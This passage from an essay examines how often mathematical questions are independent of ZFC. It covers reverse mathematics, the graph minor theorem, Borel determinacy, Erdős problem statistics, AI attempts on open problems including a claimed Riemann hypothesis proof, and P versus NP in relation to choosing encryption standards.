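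Even if Feferman is right, PA need not settle every question that scientists could ask about their models. For example, elementary mathematics can describe the lattice of particles that encodes a search for contradictions in ZFC, but ZFC does not settle whether that lattice is gapped. Because Feferman's hypothesis concerns the theorems that scientists use, it is good evidence that an agent could do ordinary physics and engineering with axioms no stronger than PA, but weaker evidence that those axioms would settle unusual questions.

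### The graph minor theorem

Some theorems of ordinary mathematics can't be proved in any of the five systems. One is about graphs, which are finite networks of points and connecting lines. A graph is a minor of another if we can obtain it from the other by deleting points and lines and by shrinking lines until their endpoints merge. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved, in well over 500 pages, that every infinite sequence of graphs contains one that is a minor of a later one.

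This theorem implies that a fast algorithm exists for testing any property that passes from a graph to its minors. One such property is that we can draw the graph on the surface of a doughnut without any lines crossing. A smallest obstacle is a graph that lacks the property but whose smaller minors all have it. No smallest obstacle is a minor of another, so by the theorem there are only finitely many. To test a graph, we need only check whether it contains one of them as a minor, and Robertson and Seymour gave a method for this whose running time grows with the cube of the number of points. However, the theorem gives no way to find the obstacles, so we may know that a fast algorithm exists without being able to write it down.

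Friedman, Robertson and Seymour showed in 1987 that Π¹₁-CA₀ does not prove the graph minor theorem, even for graphs that we can draw on a flat page without crossings. They also showed that Π¹₁-CA₀ proves a version about tree-width, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree, for each particular tree-width but not for all tree-widths at once. PA has the same limitation with the towers in Goodstein's theorem.

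For three decades, logicians had no upper bound on the axioms needed to prove the full graph minor theorem. Krombholz and Rathjen (2019), in *Upper bounds on the graph minor theorem*, found that Π¹₁-CA₀ with two stronger forms of induction is enough. Most of the long proof needs only ACA₀, because it concerns finite graphs on surfaces that we can describe by polygons. Inductions in a handful of the papers that make up the proof need more. The whole proof fits within second-order arithmetic, so an agent that reasons in ZFC can use the theorem without adding axioms.

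The theorem also shows that the five systems do not capture the exact strength of every theorem. *The reverse mathematics of wqos and bqos* (2017) points out that the theorem does not imply any axiom about which sets exist, although Π¹₁-CA₀ is too weak to prove it. It is therefore not equivalent to the main axiom of any system above RCA₀.

### Borel determinacy

The best-known theorem that needs much more of ZFC is about infinite games. Two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance. The game is determined if one of the players has a strategy that always wins. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that the game is determined whenever the set of winning sequences is Borel (built up from simple sets in countably many steps).

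The axioms needed to prove determinacy depend on the game's winning rule. If the first player wins by reaching a goal, determinacy is equivalent to the main axiom of ATR₀. If the first player must also never enter a forbidden position, determinacy is equivalent to the main axiom of Π¹₁-CA₀. Antonio Montalbán and Richard Shore showed that second-order arithmetic cannot prove determinacy for slightly more complicated rules.

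Friedman proved in 1971, before Martin proved Borel determinacy, that any proof covering all Borel rules would have to use very large sets. In finite-order arithmetic, which is enough for Grothendieck's tools, we can start from the whole numbers and take the set of all subsets any fixed finite number of times. Borel determinacy requires uncountably many of these steps, and carrying them out in ZFC requires the replacement axiom.

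Martin's paper also appeared in the *Annals*, but its theorem is about infinite sequences, so it does not contradict Friedman's conjecture. An agent is unlikely to need the theorem. If a game has a finite horizon and finitely many options, the agent can find the best strategy by working backwards from the end. Even when play never ends, a computer can solve the goal-and-forbidden-position game if there are only finitely many positions.

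### Whether the sample is biased

All this evidence comes from theorems already proved. Mathematicians normally work from familiar axioms, so even if independence were common, questions that needed stronger axioms would stay open and logicians would never measure them. Krombholz and Rathjen add that the theorems studied in reverse mathematics mostly date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and have proofs of at most a few pages. Nobody has analysed the large body of mathematics behind Wiles's proof in comparable detail.

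The bias explains why known theorems can be proved in ZFC, but not why most need only much weaker axioms. Mathematicians may use any axiom of ZFC, and Grothendieck's school used axioms beyond it. If many facts about numbers needed the stronger axioms of ZFC, we would expect to know more theorems about numbers or programs that need them, as Borel determinacy does. The gap between the axioms mathematicians allow themselves and those their theorems need is therefore evidence that ordinary questions rarely require strong axioms.

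Although mathematicians are allowed to use strong axioms, they have little practice in applying large infinite sets to finite problems and may miss theorems that depend on such sets. Friedman (1998) expected that new axioms would eventually become essential in concrete mathematics. This is compatible with his conjecture about EFA, which is about published theorems, not those mathematicians might find if they learn to use stronger axioms.

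The graph minor theorem, a recent result, needs stronger axioms than almost all older theorems, which suggests that looking only at short, old proofs makes the axioms ordinary theorems need seem weaker than they are. But its proof fits within second-order arithmetic, and the tools behind Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fit within finite-order arithmetic, so neither needs anything close to all of ZFC.

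Problems that mathematicians posed before anyone could solve them are a fairer sample, because nobody chose them for having a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is one, and its proof did not require a new axiom.

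## How often open problems turn out to be independent

The mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing unsolved problems, mostly about whole numbers, graphs and sets of points. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. Erdős and his colleagues didn't know whether the axioms could settle these problems when they posed them, so the share that turned out to be independent gives a rough base rate for open problems.

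### Counting the Erdős problems

Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, gives the status of all 1,221 problems in the database on 17 October 2026.

| Status | Problems | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, disproved or otherwise solved | 576 | Someone has found the answer |
| Completely open | 593 | Nobody has found the answer |
| Falsifiable | 25 | Open, but a finite computation would refute the claim if it is false |
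| Verifiable | 7 | Open, but a finite computation would prove the claim if it is true |
| Decidable | 8 | A finite computation would give the answer, but nobody has completed it |
| Not provable in ZFC | 3 | ZFC might still refute the claim |
| Not disprovable in ZFC | 6 | ZFC might still prove the claim |
| Independent of ZFC | 3 | ZFC can do neither |

The eight decidable problems are not independent, but they may still be impractical to solve. Huschenbeth (2026) suggests in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* that the computation for one of them is "galactic". Bloom says in the same discussion that some labels are a matter of taste, for instance when a claim has been proved for all sufficiently large numbers and only a finite check remains.

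Only three problems are known to be fully independent. For another nine, we know only that ZFC cannot prove one of the two possible answers, so ZFC might still prove the other. This happened with an earlier problem about the chromatic number of a graph, which is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that joined points always differ. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether there is a function F such that every graph with chromatic number ℵ₁ contains, for each large enough n, a subgraph with chromatic number n and at most F(n) points. Saharon Shelah showed that ZFC cannot prove that the answer is yes. The question might then have been independent, but in 2020 Chris Lambie-Hanson constructed a counterexample in ZFC, so the answer is no.

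With three independent problems against 576 resolved ones, the rate of independence is about 0.5%. If all nine half-results also end in independence, the rate is 12 out of 588, or about 2%.

### What the independent problems are about

A question that looks like ordinary analysis can turn out to be independent. An entire function is a function of complex numbers that a single power series defines everywhere. Erdős proved that the continuum hypothesis is equivalent to the existence of an uncountable family of entire functions whose members together take only countably many different values at each point. The continuum hypothesis is independent of the standard axioms of set theory, so the existence of such a family is too.

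Half of the proof is short. Suppose the continuum hypothesis is false, and take ℵ₁ functions from such a family. Any two of them agree at only countably many points. There are only ℵ₁ pairs, so there are at most ℵ₁ points where some pair agrees. The complex plane has more than ℵ₁ points, so it has a point where no two of the functions agree. At that point they take uncountably many values.

Erdős then asked whether a family as large as the set of real numbers could take fewer than that many values at every point. If the continuum hypothesis is true, his own theorem shows that it can. Kumar and Shelah (2017), in *On a question about families of entire functions*, proved that if the hypothesis is false, ZFC does not settle the question.

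Another example is a problem for which Erdős and András Hajnal offered $250. They asked whether there is an infinite graph that has no four points all joined to each other and is not a union of countably many triangle-free graphs. According to *Infinite K_4-free graphs are the union of triangle-free countable graphs*, Shelah proved that ZFC cannot rule out such a graph, but nobody knows whether ZFC proves that one exists. One problem in the database is to determine which set-theoretic assumptions make a certain three-colouring of the plane possible.

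All these questions concern infinite sets, and the 12 problems in the table almost certainly do too. If someone proved that ZFC cannot refute a falsifiable claim, the claim would be true, so Bloom's site could list it as proved. An independence proof for any other ordinary question about whole numbers would be famous, since Friedman has spent decades designing finite statements that ZFC cannot prove. Forcing, the usual method of proving independence in set theory, cannot prove that questions about whole numbers are independent. It also cannot do so for many of the questions about infinite sets of whole numbers that make up much of Erdős's number theory.

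If none of the problems about finite objects has turned out to be independent, we can estimate an upper bound on the true rate. If each problem has a chance p of being independent, the chance of finding none among 576 is (1 − p)^576, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/576, or 0.5%. A rate above 0.5% would therefore be unlikely if the problems were a random sample. Some of the 576 problems are about infinite sets, but leaving out 50 of them would raise the bound only to 0.57%.

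The problems are not a random sample, though. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom decided which ones to include and, where Erdős had been unclear, worked out the most sensible version. The problems also reflect Erdős's taste for short questions in a few fields. The most serious bias is that the calculation uses only settled problems.

### A list with many more independent problems

The rate is much higher in set theory. *The Erdős-Hajnal problem list* (Komjáth, 2024) describes what has happened to the 82 open problems in set theory that Erdős and Hajnal circulated in 1967. At least three of the first 19, or about 16%, include a question that ZFC does not settle, if certain large cardinals are consistent. Several of the others are still open. Erdős later wrote that many of the problems on the list had turned out to be undecidable.

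A small change can turn a provable statement into an independent one. Erdős and Richard Rado proved that, however the pairs of countable ordinals are coloured red or blue, there is either an uncountable set whose pairs are all red, or an infinite increasing sequence followed by one larger ordinal, with every pair among them blue. If we ask for two larger ordinals after the sequence instead of one, the continuum hypothesis implies that some colouring has neither, but Stevo Todorcevic showed that ZFC cannot prove that such a colouring exists.

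Techniques from independence proofs can also settle problems. James Baumgartner and Hajnal answered another question on the list by first proving that the answer is yes if an extra axiom holds. They then showed that using forcing to make the axiom true cannot change the answer from no to yes, so the result is a theorem of ZFC. Fred Galvin soon found a proof that did not use forcing.

Of the 23 problems from many fields of mathematics that David Hilbert published in 1900, the continuum hypothesis is the only single yes-or-no question known to be independent of ZFC, and it is about infinite sets. An agent that asks about programs, circuits or other finite objects should therefore not use set theory's base rate for independence.

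### What AI attempts add

AI systems now try thousands of open problems, and their results could give a second estimate. Most announcements do not help, because companies announce successes and say little about failures. Terence Tao made this criticism in a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) cite in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They built a test from a fixed set of 68 Erdős problems. Bloom chose the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each AI had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean.

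Two other sources give the number of problems tried. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind agent that worked on Erdős problems and on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the results that OpenAI released in October.

| Test | Problems tried | Results | Share |
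|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind agent, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| DeepMind agent, integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI's internal model | About 4,000 | 372 | About 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hardest Erdős problems | 68 | 2 | 3% |

The shares are not strictly comparable. The 353 Erdős problems were separate formal statements, but some were parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine successes covered seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. In OpenAI's release, 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Leech and colleagues also count 78 counterexamples, but their summary has no separate figure for proofs of independence.

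We can infer little about independence from the failures, because an AI that runs out of time while searching for a proof gets the same result whether the problem is independent or merely hard. The attempts were also short by the standards of research. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time per result, and a problem still unsolved after three hours may be solvable with months of work.

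Better evidence comes from problems that had resisted people for decades. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude had found. That conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed. People had failed to prove both conjectures because they were false, so the long record of failure was not a sign that they could not be settled.

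Contributors to the Erdős database marked 177 of its existing problems as resolved between September 2025 and mid-October 2026, although Willems cautions that the dates do not show whether AI helped. If most of the old problems had been independent, so many could not have been resolved. The pace then dropped to one change in 38 days, which could mean that the remaining problems are harder or only that contributors had not updated the database.

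Of the results in OpenAI's release that Leech and colleagues describe, the closest to an independence result is a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians completed a proof of the same for solutions in whole numbers in 1970. The OpenAI model's 62-page proof builds on two other new results from the release.

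By the same argument as for halting, this theorem implies that if ZFC is sound, then for infinitely many equations with no solution in fractions, ZFC cannot prove that no such solution exists. The theorem does not show that any equation people already cared about is among them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

For more than 150 years, the Riemann hypothesis was the most prominent open problem that someone might have suspected was unprovable. It is the claim that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function lie on one line, and these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Computers had checked an enormous number of zeros without finding an exception. In 2003 Gregory Chaitin, whose incompleteness theorem concerns the complexity of numbers, discussed whether mathematicians should adopt the hypothesis as an axiom.

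OpenAI's October release included a proof that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function lies in the outer quarter of the strip that must contain them. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the full Riemann Hypothesis and a generalisation of it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages.

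Five days later Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Six different kernels accepted this version, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A more readable version has about 300,000 lines. The length of the first known proof is therefore a poor guide to how long a proof has to be.

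A Lean proof does not by itself show that ZFC proves the hypothesis, because Lean's logic is stronger. The difference is unlikely to matter, though. The argument draws on much of modern number theory, and McLarty has rebuilt the general tools of Grothendieck's school in a theory far weaker than ZFC.

Fermat's Last Theorem has a similar history. After Gödel, some people feared that it might be undecidable, but Wiles proved it. Both cases support the view that a long-standing problem is more likely to need new ideas than new axioms. But we would hear about such cases even if that view were wrong, because a famous problem that is independent would remain open.

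### What these counts miss

Suppose that 10% of the 1,221 Erdős problems, or 122, are statements about whole numbers that are independent of ZFC. Nobody could prove or disprove them in ZFC, so they would remain among the unresolved problems. Suppose also that mathematicians have so far had only a 1% chance of proving each one independent. We would then expect about one proof of independence, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^122, or 29%. Having no proof of independence so far for a problem about finite objects is therefore quite compatible with a rate of 10%.

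The 0.5% bound depends on mathematicians being about as good at recognising independent problems as at solving the others. This may be roughly true for statements about infinite sets, because forcing is a flexible and well-understood way to prove independence, but it is not true for statements of arithmetic.

Mathematicians know only a few ways to show that a strong theory cannot prove a statement of arithmetic. One is to show that the statement implies that the theory is consistent, as Friedman does. Another, which works for Goodstein's theorem, is to show that the statement requires a function to grow faster than any function the theory can prove is defined for every input. A third is to encode a computation, such as a search for contradictions, in the objects that the statement describes. It is usually not obvious how to apply any of these methods to an ordinary question about primes or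 graphs.

If a universal statement such as Goldbach's conjecture is independent, it must be true, so proving its independence is at least as hard as proving the conjecture with extra axioms allowed.

The database might list an independent problem as proved. Of the 576 resolved problems, 313 have solutions in Lean, whose axioms are stronger than ZFC. If one of those solutions needed the extra strength, the problem would be independent of ZFC, but people might not notice. This is unlikely, because mathematicians seldom need such strong axioms for questions like the Erdős problems.

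The form of an open problem can show in advance which of its possible answers ZFC might fail to prove. One example is the problem of colouring every point of the plane, with as few colours as possible, so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that it might be independent of ZFC. With the axiom of choice, a given number of colours is enough for the plane exactly when it is enough for every finite set of points in the plane. If the answer is 7, some finite set needs seven colours, and a computer could in principle verify this, so ZFC would prove it. ZFC can therefore fail to prove the answer only if it is 5 or 6. Even then the question would have a definite answer, because a program searching for a finite set that needs more colours would run forever.

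The counts alone cannot rule out that many of the unresolved problems are independent. Setting aside the eight decidable problems, 637 of the 1,221 are unresolved, so the rate of independence could in principle be as high as 52%. The main reasons to expect a much lower rate are that known theorems need little of ZFC and that many old problems have eventually been resolved.

### P versus NP

P versus NP has the clearest practical interest of the problems that might be independent. If every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve, a fast algorithm could in principle break most encryption, design circuits and find short proofs.

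"P ≠ NP" is a Π2 statement. It amounts to saying that for every program with a polynomial limit on its running time, there is an input on which the program fails to solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A proof that P versus NP is independent would not by itself reveal whether P equals NP, unlike a proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent, which would reveal the answer.

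If P = NP but ZFC could not prove it, people could still use a polynomial-time algorithm. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that runs all possible programs in parallel, giving each a fixed share of the time, and checks their outputs. If any program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, so does Levin's method. Nobody has to prove that the program works, because the method checks each assignment directly. But a long program gets so small a share of the time that the method is useless in practice.

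Aaronson's 2003 survey *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* describes the obstacles to proving that the question is independent of a strong theory. The independence results it covers are for weak theories or for artificial versions of the question. For example, Alexander Razborov showed in 1995 that one weak theory of arithmetic cannot prove that SAT requires large circuits, if sufficiently strong pseudorandom generators exist. These generators are programs that stretch a short random string into a long one that no small circuit can tell from a truly random string. The theory is far weaker than PA, so the result is little evidence about whether ZFC can settle P versus NP.

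Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft obtained an artificial version for strong theories in 1976. It uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step. Some oracles make P and NP equal, and others make them differ. We can describe an oracle that behaves like one that makes them differ, but switches permanently to behaving like one that makes them equal on inputs longer than the shortest proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the switch never happens, and P and NP differ with this oracle. But a proof of this in ZFC would let ZFC prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. The trick relies entirely on how we describe the oracle, and the original question has no oracle.

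### What independence would imply about algorithms

Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi found a more informative obstacle in 1992. They considered PA₁, which is PA with every true universal statement added as an axiom. No program can list these axioms, but PA₁ is useful because arguments based on fast-growing functions, like the one for Goodstein's theorem, show independence from PA₁ as well as from PA. Ben-David and Halevi proved that if PA₁ does not prove P ≠ NP, then SAT has algorithms that run in very close to polynomial time on infinitely many input lengths.

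The argument goes as follows.

1. List all programs that might solve SAT, and stop the kth program after n^k + k steps on inputs of length n. If P = NP, some program on the list solves SAT and the conclusion is immediate. Suppose from now on that P ≠ NP, so every program on the list makes a mistake somewhere.
2. Let g be a function that PA can prove has a value for every k, and suppose that for every k the kth program makes a mistake on some input of length at most g(k).
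3. That supposition is then a true universal statement, since for each k we can check it by trying finitely many inputs. It is therefore an axiom of PA₁, and PA₁ can use it to prove P ≠ NP.
4. So if PA₁ does not prove P ≠ NP, then for every such g there is some k for which the kth program makes no mistakes up to length g(k). There must be infinitely many such k, because we could otherwise correct g at the finitely many exceptions.

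PA can prove that very fast-growing functions, such as the function g(k) whose value is a tower of k twos, always have a value. If the fifth program were one of those in step 4, it would solve SAT correctly in about n^5 steps for every input anyone could write down. A single algorithm can use all these programs by trying the first few on the list and checking any assignment they lead to.

The theorem does not identify the easy lengths. There must be infinitely many stretches of them, but the first could begin far beyond any practical input. The theorem also doesn't cover every possible proof of independence, since someone might find a method that shows independence from PA but not from PA₁. It does show that the known growth-rate method could succeed only if SAT were much easier, at some lengths, than most computer scientists believe. If SAT is substantially harder than polynomial at every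 large length, PA₁ proves P ≠ NP, so PA would need at most one more true universal statement as an axiom to prove it. The same argument works with ZFC in place of PA.

### Choosing an encryption standard

Knowing whether P = NP would seldom settle which encryption standard an organisation should choose. If P = NP, the polynomial-time algorithm for breaking a standard might still be too slow to use. If P ≠ NP, a particular standard might still be weak, because P ≠ NP means only that every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs, whereas encryption has to be hard to break for nearly every key that people generate. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, also relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

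Companies that learn of attacks on particular systems can change their choice of cryptography without knowing whether P = NP. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected, and both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

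The test for decision-relevance gives the same result. Suppose that switching standards costs an organisation 1 unit, a successful attack on the old standard would cost it 1,000, and the new standard is safe. It should switch if the chance of an attack is above 0.1%. After a warning like the one in December, it might estimate that chance at 5% if P = NP and 4% if P ≠ NP. Switching is better in both cases, so knowing whether P = NP would not change the decision.

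The answer to P versus NP could matter if it moved the estimate across the threshold, but a bare proof either way would not be enough to do that. A proof of P = NP that came with a practical algorithm would change the decision, but the algorithm would be a concrete attack that anyone could test on real keys. A proof that no program of a given size can break a given system within a given time would also help, but that question is finite.
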